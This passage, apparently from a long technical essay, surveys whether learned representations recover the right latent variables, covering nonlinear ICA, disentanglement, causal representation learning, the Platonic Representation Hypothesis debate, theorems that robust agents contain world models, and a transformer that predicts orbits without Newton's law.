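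This depends on the normal distribution. Suppose instead that Z₁ and Z₂ are fair coin tosses, worth 1 or −1. Then V is 0 whenever U isn't, so U and V are not independent. If we know that the right variables are independent and that the data are linear mixtures of them, we can therefore reject U and V. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) describe this approach, called independent component analysis, in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*.

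Independence no longer singles out one set of variables once the mixing can be nonlinear. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998; full version 1999) showed that without limits on the mixing functions there are always infinitely many solutions. For example, each person's weight can be replaced with its percentile among people of the same height. At every height the percentiles run evenly from 0 to 100, so percentile is independent of height, and the two together determine the weight. Height and this percentile are therefore independent variables that explain the data completely, but so are weight and a person's height percentile among people of the same weight. By the same construction, the brightness of an image's top left corner could be called one of the image's independent causes.

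In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues applied this kind of argument to disentanglement. A representation is disentangled if changing one of the factors behind the data, such as an object's colour, changes only one of the learned variables. They proved that for any two or more independent latent variables whose distribution has a density, there are infinitely many reversible recodings that keep the distribution the same but make every new variable depend on every old one.

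The theorem covers variables spread evenly between 0 and 1. A plain rotation would change their distribution, but converting each variable into a normally distributed one, rotating the pair, and converting back preserves it. With a rotation of 45 degrees, this turns (0.84, 0.50) into (0.76, 0.24). A method that uses only the data gives the same answer whether the original or the recoded variables produced them, so it must be wrong in at least one case.

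Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that disentanglement can work in practice, because real data may have structure that a suitable inductive bias can use. But the bias must both lead the method to a definite answer and match the process that produced the data.

### Twelve thousand attempts

To see how well existing biases work, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 networks on seven artificial collections of images of simple shapes, toys and cars, for which they had a record of the true factors. They tested six methods, all of which compress an image into ten numbers and reconstruct the image from them, with an extra term in the training objective meant to encourage disentanglement. They ran each method with six strengths of that term and 50 random seeds.

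The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. The seed mattered enough that a run with a bad setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to tell which runs had happened to disentangle the factors well without knowing the true factors. Measures that don't require the true factors, such as reconstruction error, didn't consistently track disentanglement. Settings that had scored well on one dataset did at least as well as a random choice in 59.3% of comparisons on another dataset, compared with 80.7% on the same dataset with a new random seed. The longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that measures of disentanglement don't always agree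 with one another.

The results fit the theorem. If a method mainly rewards independence, U and V meet that criterion as well as Z₁ and Z₂ do, and something else has to determine which pair the method learns. However, seeds can also affect the outcome because training gets stuck, so the experiment doesn't prove that the theorem explains the results.

### What a change reveals

So far, the data have come from a single set of conditions. Suppose we add data from a second environment, where the mean of Z₁ is higher by 2 and Z₂ is unchanged. The mean of U is then about 1.41 higher, and the mean of V is about 1.41 lower. Both descriptions are accurate, but a learner that expects changes to affect few variables will prefer Z₁ and Z₂, because only Z₁ changed.

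Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, give a general account of how such changes help. They take the logarithm of each latent state's probability density in the new environment and subtract its logarithm in the old one. In the example, the difference is

2Z₁ − 2 = 1.41U − 1.41V − 2

The two sides are the same quantity in different coordinates. Yi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, if two models agree on the data from every observed environment, a recoding that preserves these differences converts one model into the other. The variables are identifiable if the assumptions allow only harmless recodings, such as relabelling. Here, requiring the difference to depend on a single variable rules out U and V.

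Is that requirement just a preference for Z₁ and Z₂ under another name? With one change it nearly is. Whichever direction the mean moves in, some rotated pair has an axis in that direction, so a learner can always say that one variable moved. With two changes the requirement can fail. If a third environment raises the mean of U alone, at 45 degrees to the earlier change, no linear pair of independent variables moves one at a time. The learner then has to give up independence or the belief that each change affects one variable. (More variables need more changes. With three independent normal variables, a single shift fixes one axis, and the other two can still rotate.)

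### One intervention for each variable

Independence is often a bad assumption for the variables people care about. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of sinks and mirrors, which tend to appear in the same photographs although one can remove either without the other. Causal representation learning drops the requirement of independence and uses data such as pixels to look for latent variables that one can intervene on separately, and for the causal arrows between them.

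Squires and colleagues show how this can fail when an intervention is missing. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be independent noise with variance 1, and let

Z₂ = ε₂

Z₁ = −Z₂ + ε₁

X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂

X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂

Only X₁ and X₂ are observed. In the first model, Z₂ causes Z₁. A rival model instead uses the variables W₁ = Z₁ + Z₂ and W₂ = Z₂. Because W₁ equals ε₁, the rival model has no arrow between W₁ and W₂. Spirtes and Eberhardt studied this kind of translation.

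Telling the models apart requires the right experiment. A perfect intervention on a variable removes the influence of its causes, but the variable may still be random. The table gives the variances and covariance of X₁ and X₂ after two perfect interventions, the second added here to complete the example.

| What happens | Variance of X₁ | Variance of X₂ | Covariance | Can the rival fit this by changing at most one variable? |
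|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 13 | −16 | Yes |
| The variance of Z₂ drops to ¼ | 8 | 6.25 | −7 | Yes, by changing W₂ |
| Independent noise of variance 1 replaces Z₁ | 8 | 5 | −6 | No |

In the rival model, a perfect intervention on W₁ would leave X₁ with a variance of more than 16. A perfect intervention on W₂ could reduce that variance to 8, but the covariance would then be −7.

The general theorem is that data from the undisturbed system and from one perfect intervention on each latent variable are enough to recover the variables and the causal graph. It assumes that the causal relationships and the mixing are linear, and that different latent states give different observations. In the worst case, all of these interventions are necessary, because different models can fit all the data if even one variable lacks an intervention. If the interventions alter a variable's dependence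 on its causes without removing that dependence, the data still determine which variables are upstream of which, but not always which causes are direct.

The learner doesn't have to be told which variable each intervention changed, because the theorem shows that this can be recovered too. This is progress on Sofia and Omar's problem, since Omar doesn't need to say in advance what he left alone. He only needs to assume that there is some set of variables for which each of his actions disturbed one mechanism. That assumption can be wrong in ways that show up in the data, and Squires and colleagues give a statistical test of some of its consequences.

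The answer still depends on which actions the experimenter can take. If the equipment had replaced W₁, rather than Z₁, with independent noise, the same theorem would have singled out W₁ and W₂. Squires and colleagues suggest exposing cells to small molecules that each disrupt one mechanism, but they don't expect all molecules to be that selective.

The method may also need a lot of data. In simulations based on real gene measurements, Squires and colleagues recovered the model using between 1 million and 100 million samples. The real dataset had only 90,000 cells.

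### Weaker assumptions and weaker conclusions

Later theorems relax some of these assumptions. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) allows more latent variables than measurements if the noise is not Gaussian. Variances and covariances are not enough in this case, so the paper also uses higher-order cumulants, which are statistics that describe the shape of the distribution in more detail.

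*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) allows nonlinear mixing and environments in which several variables change at once, but it requires the environments to differ in many ways. Even for a single cause with a single effect, its conditions require at least eight environments, compared with three for Squires and colleagues.

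*Causal Representation Meets Stochastic Modeling under Generic Geometry* (Ren, Wang and Huang, 2026) studies events in continuous time, such as neurons firing, where one event can make others more likely. It reports conditions under which the data determine the hidden processes even when the mixing that produces the data loses information.

| Result | Assumptions about the latent variables | Assumptions about the mixing | What else it needs | What it recovers |
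|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear causal relationships | Linear and reversible | One perfect intervention on each variable | The variables and the graph |
| *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* | Linear relationships with non-Gaussian noise | Linear, possibly with fewer measurements than latent variables | One perfect intervention on each variable | The graph, the strengths of its arrows and the mixing |
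| Ng and colleagues | Nonlinear effects with added Gaussian noise | Smooth and reversible | Many sufficiently different environments | The graph, and each variable except for possible mixing with some of its causes |
| Ren and colleagues | Events that affect the rates of later events | Possibly irreversible | Event rates with stable statistics over time | The processes and their influence on one another, at the time resolution of the data |

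Suppose that, in the robot arm, the upper arm's direction A affects the forearm's direction B in a way that varies between environments. The theorem of Ng and colleagues recovers A and the arrow from A to B, but in place of B it may return a mixture such as B − A, which is the elbow angle. An intervention that cut B off from A could distinguish B from B − A, but the theorem doesn't require one. So the weaker assumptions don't settle the choice between joint angles and absolute directions.

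### Tests on real apparatus

To check whether a method has found the right variables, researchers need to know what those variables are, which they seldom do outside simulations. *CausalVerse* (2025) provides realistic simulated images and videos with a full record of the variables behind them. Li and colleagues used it to compare training objectives and found that the benefit of causal constraints depended strongly on the training task, which identifiability theorems usually do not specify.

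Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, built a test from a real device, a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotating polarisers in between. A computer sets the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarisers. A method must recover these five inputs from the camera images and, in some tests, other sensor readings. The images contain enough information to do this, since an ordinary network trained with the right answers could recover all five inputs from them.

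Gamella and colleagues tested one method from each of three families, and none recovered all the inputs:

- A contrastive method compared undisturbed data with data from interventions on each input. The correlation between its variables and the true inputs averaged 0.285, where 1 is perfect. On images from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel, it averaged 0.891.
- A multiview method looked for what two sets of measurements have in common. It recovered the colours from the images and the light sensors, but it failed to recover the polariser angles from the images and the angle sensors, even though the angle sensors report the angles almost perfectly.
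- A method for time series, CITRIS, received a record of which input had changed at each step. The variable it assigned to each input predicted only about 9% of that input's variation on average, and 12% in the simulator.

The contrastive method probably failed because of noise. Its theory allows some noise in the mixing, but its implementation assumes none, and the real light flickers in a way that interacts with the camera. The other two methods did about as badly in the simulator, so they may have failed in training even if their assumptions were good enough. Gamella and colleagues tried many settings and reproduced earlier results on synthetic data to rule out bugs, but they couldn't rule out a poor architecture or too little data.

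These failures show that a proof of identifiability is weak evidence that a working system will find the variables. They don't refute the theorems, which apply to unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The experiment is also limited because a computer generated the causal relationships between the inputs. It tests assumptions about how inputs become images, but not whether causal relationships in nature have the assumed form.

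The scoring also assumes which variables are right. How much light gets through the polarisers depends mainly on the difference between their angles, θ₁ − θ₂. Turning both by 10 degrees leaves the brightness unchanged, and only reflections at the edge of the image reveal the separate angles. A method that found θ₁ − θ₂ would have the variable that matters most for brightness, but it would score lower because the motors turn each polariser separately. This interventionist standard is sensible for someone who controls the motors.

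Two papers use the same kind of tunnel for an easier problem. *CDFM* (2026) reports strong results in inferring causal arrows between measured variables, and *CIDER-FM* (2026) estimates how the red light affects one sensor while the polariser angles are hidden. Both start with the variables already named, so neither tests whether a method can find them.

### Fixed sensors and local changes

Squires, Ng, Yi and their colleagues all assume that changes are limited in some way and that the mixing stays the same across environments. The second assumption gives a learner a reason to reject grue. If one environment is the years before 2030 and the other is the years after, an ordinary camera turns green and blue into pixels by the same rule in both. The rule for grue and bleen would have to flip in 2030, so grue can't be the latent variable if the mixing is fixed.

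The first of the five views, that learners must accept the variables they are given, therefore needs some revision. Locatello and colleagues' theorem supports its premise that data alone can't determine the variables. But a learner may need to accept only a general belief about how things change, which names no variables and which data from further environments can sometimes refute. The results support the interventionist view most, because actions no longer have to come with labels for what they change. They also support the view that the world fixes the variables, but only if changes in the world really are local no matter who describes them.

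The argument against grue also depends on the camera. With the instrument that uses a built-in clock to light up for grue things, the rule for grue stays fixed and the rule for green flips in 2030. A learner with only that instrument as a sensor would reject green for the same reason.

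## Do separately trained systems arrive at the same representation?

If many sets of variables fit the same data, separately trained networks could easily end up with different ones. If they agree, that needs explaining, and one possible explanation is that they have all found the structure of the world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue for this explanation in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They claim that neural networks trained with different objectives, data and even media, such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows on a wall. The training data correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks increasingly recover the reality that produces them.

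### What is supposed to converge

Huh and colleagues compare networks by their kernels. A network turns input i into a list of numbers f(i), and the kernel gives the inner product of these lists for every pair of inputs:

K(i, j) = f(i) · f(j)

Two networks with the same kernel treat the same inputs as similar, but they needn't have the same variables, because rotating the axes leaves every inner product unchanged. Even complete convergence would therefore leave open the choice between Z₁ and Z₂ and the rotated pair U and V. A 2023 study that Huh and colleagues cite bears more directly on variables. It found "Rosetta neurons", single units that respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models. (The features that sparse autoencoders extract from a single model are often less reproducible.)

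Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. The more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations will work for all of them. A larger network is more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. And deep networks tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

They also prove convergence for an idealised world of discrete events. The learner is contrastive, which here means that it learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs picked at random. Under mild conditions, its best representation satisfies

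f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + a constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. Suppose lightning and thunder each make up 1% of events, and the probability of the pair is 0.5%. The logarithm is then log 50, or about 3.9. If every event produces its own distinct image and its own distinct sound, these probabilities are the same for images as for sounds, so a network trained on either ends up with the same kernel.

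The proof fails if a sensor loses information. A tracker on the robot's hand gives the same reading for the high-elbow and low-elbow postures, which a camera can tell apart. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that representations would then converge only to the extent that the sources share information. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions did bring language models' representations closer to those of vision models.

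Huh and colleagues draw their main evidence from existing models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to each other. Language models that predicted text better also had representations more similar to those of vision models, when compared on Wikipedia images and their captions. The highest similarity score in that comparison was 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or real disagreement.

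### Two measures on five items

What a score of 0.16 means depends on the measure. Suppose three models each represent five items by a single number:

| Item | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Horse | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| Van | 11 | 15 | 11 |

Nearest-neighbour overlap, the measure behind the 0.16, is the average share of an item's nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Suppose we count one neighbour per item. In both A and B, the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog, the dog's is the cat, the horse's is the dog, and the car and the van are nearest to each other, so the overlap is 1. A and C have the same nearest neighbour only for the car and the van, two of the five items, so their overlap is 0.4.

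Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the whole arrangement. It shifts each model's numbers so that they average 0, computes each model's kernel, which is a table of inner products, and measures how closely the two tables match, from 0 to 1. When each model uses a single number, CKA is the squared correlation between the two lists of positions. It is 0.28 for A and B, because B puts the horse far from everything else, and 0.93 for A and C, which differ only in the order of three nearby animals. The two measures therefore rank the pairs in opposite orders.

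The Wikipedia comparison used 1,024 image–caption pairs and compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two models. A score of 0.16 means the models shared an average of 1.6 of those ten neighbours. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 (k/(n − 1), for k neighbours and n items). The agreement is far above chance, but most of the neighbours still differ.

### Similarity that comes from size

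*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can look more alike by chance. One reason is width, the number of values in a representation. With four dimensions instead of one, a model could place all five items equally far apart. If two models did this, their CKA would be 1 even if someone shuffled the items in one of them. Random points in a space with very many dimensions are nearly equidistant, so wide networks tend towards this case. Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem, because its chance level depends only on k and n.

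The other reason is that deeper models have more layers to compare. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models give 2,304, so the deeper pair has more opportunities to get a high score by luck.

The permutation test of Gröger and colleagues corrects for both:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and keep the highest score.
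2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the images, with the same shuffle for every layer, and find the highest score again.
3. Repeat this many times, and set a threshold that unrelated models would exceed at most 5% of the time.
4. Rescale the real score to (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or to 0 if it is below the threshold.

Gröger and colleagues applied the test to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlations for other global measures fell similarly, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, the pairs shared more neighbours, but the distances between those neighbours did not become more similar. The researchers therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on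 shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement, since a shared global arrangement would also imply shared neighbourhoods.

### The reply about layers

In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argued that the calibration itself can remove a real trend. The threshold tends to follow whichever pair of layers has the highest chance score, and this need not be the pair that supplied the real score. Here is an invented case with two pairs of layers, in which calibration uses the higher chance level as its threshold:

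| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| First pair: score (chance level) | 0.36 (0.10) | 0.55 (0.10) |
| Second pair: score (chance level) | 0.25 (0.20) | 0.53 (0.50) |
| First pair, calibrated alone | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Highest score, calibrated | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The first pair of layers becomes more similar as the model grows, but the calibrated maximum halves because the threshold comes from the second pair.

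Shi and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They measured the correlation between CKA and model size within four families of language models. Calibrating the maximum changed the correlation from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ, from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA-1 and from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA. In the fourth family, Pythia, the raw score grew faster than the threshold, and the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family.

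This seems to be a good objection to one use of the test. The threshold does limit false alarms, so the test can show that two models have something in common. But the similarity left after subtracting the threshold is a poor guide to how similarity changes with model size. The objection doesn't establish global convergence either. Two of the families had only three sizes each, and for BLOOMZ an ordinary change in how the researchers scaled the numbers beforehand reversed the middle-layer trends for both neighbour overlap and CKA. Whether models converge globally remains open, and the local trend may be less secure than it looked.

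Neighbour overlap also depends on the size of the test set. With more images, an item's nearest neighbours are closer to it, so models must agree about finer differences, and overlap falls. Shi and colleagues discuss a 2026 study by Koepke and colleagues, which concluded from this fall that models share only coarse structure. In Shi and colleagues' own test with ten neighbours, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. Chance overlap fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the models went from about twice the chance level to about 14 times.

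### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separates these two differences. For a global measure that ignores exact distances, it uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the items with the least total length. Suppose the links in model A are cat–dog, dog–horse, horse–car and car–van. If model B has cat–car instead of horse–car, the trees share three of their four links.

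In the same kind of vision–language comparison, tree overlap remained after calibration and generally grew with model size. You et al. then gave shared links less weight when the models disagreed about their length. With the penalty set so that a 10% mismatch cut a link's weight to about 0.39, the models kept 39% of their local agreement and 35% of their tree agreement. With it set so that a 1% mismatch cut the weight by roughly as much, they kept about 6% of each. Some loss was inevitable, but the growth with model size also flattened. You et al. conclude that models converge on which items are related, locally and globally, and much less on the distances between them.

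The global part of that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. In the example, all three shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, while the only link between the animals and the vehicles is not shared. Shi and colleagues proved that every spanning tree contains all the nearest-neighbour links, and found that these made up about 88% of the links shared by real models. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance, but there was no clear evidence that they increased with model size.

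### Models that predict what happens next

Images and captions are static, but Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested networks that predict how a simulated environment will change after an action. They attached the same kind of predictor to several fixed image encoders and trained it on five tasks, including mazes and moving a rope. Over ten rounds of training, predictors attached to transformer encoders mostly grew more similar to a reference predictor. In the first round, similarity between predictors was usually lower than similarity between their encoders, so the later rise wasn't simply inherited from the encoders.

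The predictor attached to ResNet, a convolutional network, stayed different. Li and colleagues attribute this to architecture, but the predictor also performed poorly at planning, succeeding in 26% and 30% of trials on two tasks where the reference succeeded in 90%. Huh and colleagues expect weak models to differ from strong ones, so the result fits their hypothesis equally well.

Li and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, with small trained adapters between them. One combination solved 90% of mazes and 62% of harder tasks with a wall. Two others, whose first three layers came from a weaker planner, solved over 70% of mazes but at most 2% of the wall tasks. The representations were therefore partly interchangeable, though the adapters may have contributed to these results. All the predictors had the same design, and longer training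 did not steadily increase their similarity.

### From agreement to correctness

Suppose a network has an 80% chance of learning the right one of two candidate variables. If two such networks learn independently and agree, the probability that they are right is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. But if whatever misleads one network also misleads the other, they always agree, and the probability stays at 80%. So agreement is stronger evidence when the networks are more independent, and current networks have a lot in common.

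Separately trained systems get much of their data from the same internet. Captions are people's descriptions of photographs, so a vision model and a language model may both learn how people group things. People also chose what to photograph, mostly objects of roughly human size, and designed the cameras around human colour vision. Adding more photographs and captions would broaden the sample, but it would still depend on people's choices. The systems also share architectures and training methods. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that suit the available hardware, and that both habits could produce convergence.

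Simplicity bias, the third proposed reason for convergence, can lead networks to agree on the wrong variable, as it did with Shah and colleagues' noisy dataset. Agreement on green also doesn't count against grue, because every current network learned from data recorded before 2030.

If many networks with different seeds, objectives and training sets put the same items close together, the grouping is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. It is more likely to reflect real structure than a feature that appears in only one network, but it could equally well reflect a stable pattern in human records.

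*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) formulates the hypothesis as the assumption that one latent source generates all observations, and notes that most recent methods for aligning representations implicitly make the same assumption. These methods therefore can't provide independent evidence that a common source exists.

### What a shared representation is about

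If two vision models both place a horse photographed in fog among the dogs, its neighbours match, so this counts as agreement in the comparison. Both models may have misrepresented a horse, or they may have correctly represented something like "dog, or horse in fog". Landau and Keren apply Fodor's worry about correlation to this case, arguing that convergence doesn't determine what a representation is about because the inputs are arranged the same way on either reading.

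One response ties the content of a representation to its function. In traditional versions of this theory, an animal's internal state represents dogs if it evolved to help the animal respond to dogs, so the state is in error when a horse triggers it. Neural networks did not evolve, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea allows functions to come from learning and feedback as well. On his account, working out what a network's internal state represents would require looking at how later parts of the network use it, and which uses training stabilised because they led to success. Landau and Keren accordingly suggest studying what representations do in particular tasks. Their content would then depend partly on goals, so two models with matching neighbours could represent different things.

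Landau and Keren also describe a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. Huh and colleagues' proof supports this reading better than the metaphysical one, because it concerns how often events occur together. Two causal models can agree on those frequencies but disagree about what an intervention would do. Huh and colleagues even allow that an "event" may have no physical meaning beyond serving as an index for matching observations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is still no consensus on what the representations are converging to. The agreement theorem for natural latents has a similar limit, since it guarantees translation only between agents who already divide the data the same way.

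### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test why networks agree by removing the possible shared causes one at a time. For example, they could record the same streets at random times with a camera, a radar and a microphone, so that nobody chooses which moments to record. They would train one network on each sensor's recordings, using different days for each, and use simultaneous recordings only to compare the networks. Agreement should fall towards chance if it comes mainly from human selection and captions. If it comes from the streets, much of it should remain, although the amount of information the sensors share would limit it.

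The effect of scale is harder to test, because researchers have to compare the networks on the same items. A network trained on satellite images and one trained on photographs of leaves have few inputs in common, but researchers could compare them on a set of forests that both kinds of image cover. To test the effect of architecture, they could train convolutional networks and transformers on the same data and compare only those that perform equally well, which would avoid the ambiguity in the ResNet result.

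It would also help to add the same false association between two kinds of object to every training set. Because the association would not exist in the environment itself, the networks' agreement about it would show how much convergence a shared flaw in the data can produce.

A fall in agreement would be ambiguous, because a radar might miss what a camera records. The researchers would first have to check that each sensor's data contain the quantity in question by training an ordinary network on labelled examples to predict it, as Gamella and colleagues did for the light tunnel. If the quantity can be recovered from both sensors' data but the networks still arrange the items differently, missing information about that quantity can't be the reason.

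## Does success at a task require the right variables?

Networks that agree may share a mistake, but a mistake should eventually cause an agent to fail at something. An agent that keeps succeeding while its surroundings or goals change has presumably got something right about the world. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems that specify what it has got right.

### Agents that adapt to many changes

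In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes the best possible decision after any of a large set of changes to its environment. Each change is either an intervention that fixes a variable's value or alters it by a rule that ignores the other variables, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows which change has happened but can't practise under it first. Richens and Everitt prove that the agent must have learned the environment's causal model, in the sense that an observer could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions.

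The proof relies on finding the point where the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose an agent bets on whether a plant will flower, and wins 1 if it is right. Plants flower 80% of the time if someone fertilises them and 20% of the time if someone keeps fertiliser away. Suppose someone fertilises the plant but also cuts off its buds with probability 1 − q. The chance of flowering is then 0.8q, so "flower" is the best bet only while q is above 0.625. An observer who sees the agent switch there can calculate that fertilised plants flower with probability 0.5/0.625 = 0.8, without observing any plants. For unfertilised plants, the observer mixes in cases where someone forces the plant to flower, and similarly gets 0.2. Someone imposed both conditions from outside, so the difference between 0.8 and 0.2 is the fertiliser's causal effect.

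The general proof starts with the variables that directly affect the agent's payoff and works back through their causes. It requires that each variable has finitely many values and that the list of variables includes every common cause of the others. It also requires that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, just as the bet doesn't affect the plant, and that no single decision rule is best in every environment. The theorem can fail for exact coincidences in the probabilities, but these form a set of measure zero. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best, the observer recovers an approximate model. The model's errors grow in proportion to the agent's shortfall, and it may omit weak causal arrows.

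### The list comes first

In their worked example, Richens and Everitt say that the observer knows the set of variables and the payoff rule in advance. With a different set of variables, the observer can get a different causal graph from the same agent.

Suppose a plant is "matched" if it is fertilised and flowers, or unfertilised and doesn't flower. The chance of a match is 80% with or without fertiliser. So if the list contains fertiliser and matching instead of fertiliser and flowering, the agent's bets lead to a graph with no arrow. As in the earlier case of A, B and V, the list determines which actions change only one variable, so the agent needs different abilities for each list. But an agent that could cope with both sets of changes would satisfy the theorem for both lists, and the observer could extract both graphs.

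The theorem also does not specify how the agent encodes information internally. The agent could get these bets right by storing the switching point 0.625 for each treatment, with no internal quantity for the chance of flowering. An observer could still calculate that chance from the agent's decisions.

### Agents that reach many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe its current state and get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best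 possible agent.

Under these conditions, the agent's policy determines the probability P of every transition from one state to another after each action, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is ½ and the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best agent, the error is at most 0.11 when n is 50 and 0.03 when n is 500.

For example, suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.7. An observer asks the agent to press the button ten times and pursue one of two goals: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The proof sets up the goals so that the agent's actions show which one it is pursuing. The second goal is more likely to succeed when r is 6 (65%), and the first when r is 7 (62%). If the best possible agent switches from the second goal to the first as r goes from 6 to 7, the observer can infer that the door's probability of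 opening is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 presses, the range shrinks to about 0.69 to 0.70.

An agent that cares only about the next step needs to know which action is most likely to reach its goal state, but not whether that probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing useful about the size of any single transition probability from such an agent's policy, even if the agent is optimal.

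They also tested agents that violated the theorem's main assumption. In random environments with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals at every depth, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The result therefore seems less fragile than its worst-case assumption suggests.

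This theorem singles out variables even less than the earlier one does. Its states are bare labels, so a robot arm's posture is the same state whether it is described by θ₁ = 30° and θ₂ = 60° or by absolute directions of 30° and 90°. An agent that reaches every goal has to distinguish between postures but can use either pair of angles. The transition probabilities also don't generally show which of two variables causes the other within a single time step. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to many changes requires strictly more knowledge than reaching many goals. They add that the theorem shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

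Later work relaxes some of the conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 result to environments the agent only partly observes. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) develops "selection theorems" about robust decisions under uncertainty, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites an extension of the 2024 result to agents whose decisions affect their environment. These changes bring the theorems closer to real agents. But hiding part of the state should make the choice of variables harder to settle, because different hidden variables can produce the same observations.

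### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The theorems concern success across a wide range of changes or goals. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied a network that excelled at a single task, predicting orbits. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of the positions of its star and planets. On new systems, its average squared error in predicting the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position.

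Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits well, by fitting ellipses. Isaac Newton's variables, such as mass and force, explained the ellipses and also applied to other problems. To find out whether the transformer had made the same advance, Vafa and colleagues used what they call an inductive bias probe:

1. Choose a candidate description of the system's state. For orbits, this was the relative positions, relative velocities and masses.
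2. Make many small datasets in which the answer depends only on that state.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on each dataset, which means training it a little further.
4. Check whether the copies treat inputs with similar states similarly and inputs with different states differently.

A test on 100 datasets compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

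They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the gravitational force on a planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted the predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In these formulas, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

| Source of the predictions | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
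| Transformer, sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Transformer, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Transformer, sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Transformer, sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Transformer, sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't include distance. They are probably a sign that no simple law fitted, rather than laws that the network used. When applied to the oracle's predictions, the same procedure found Newton's law in all five samples.

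A light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so the positions may not reveal the mass that Newton's formula needs. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this problem by including two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which left only the distance to vary within a system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and the resulting formula was still wrong. In a smaller test, three language models from 2025 were given the positions in a system and ten of its 450 force values, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their predictions for the rest were poor.

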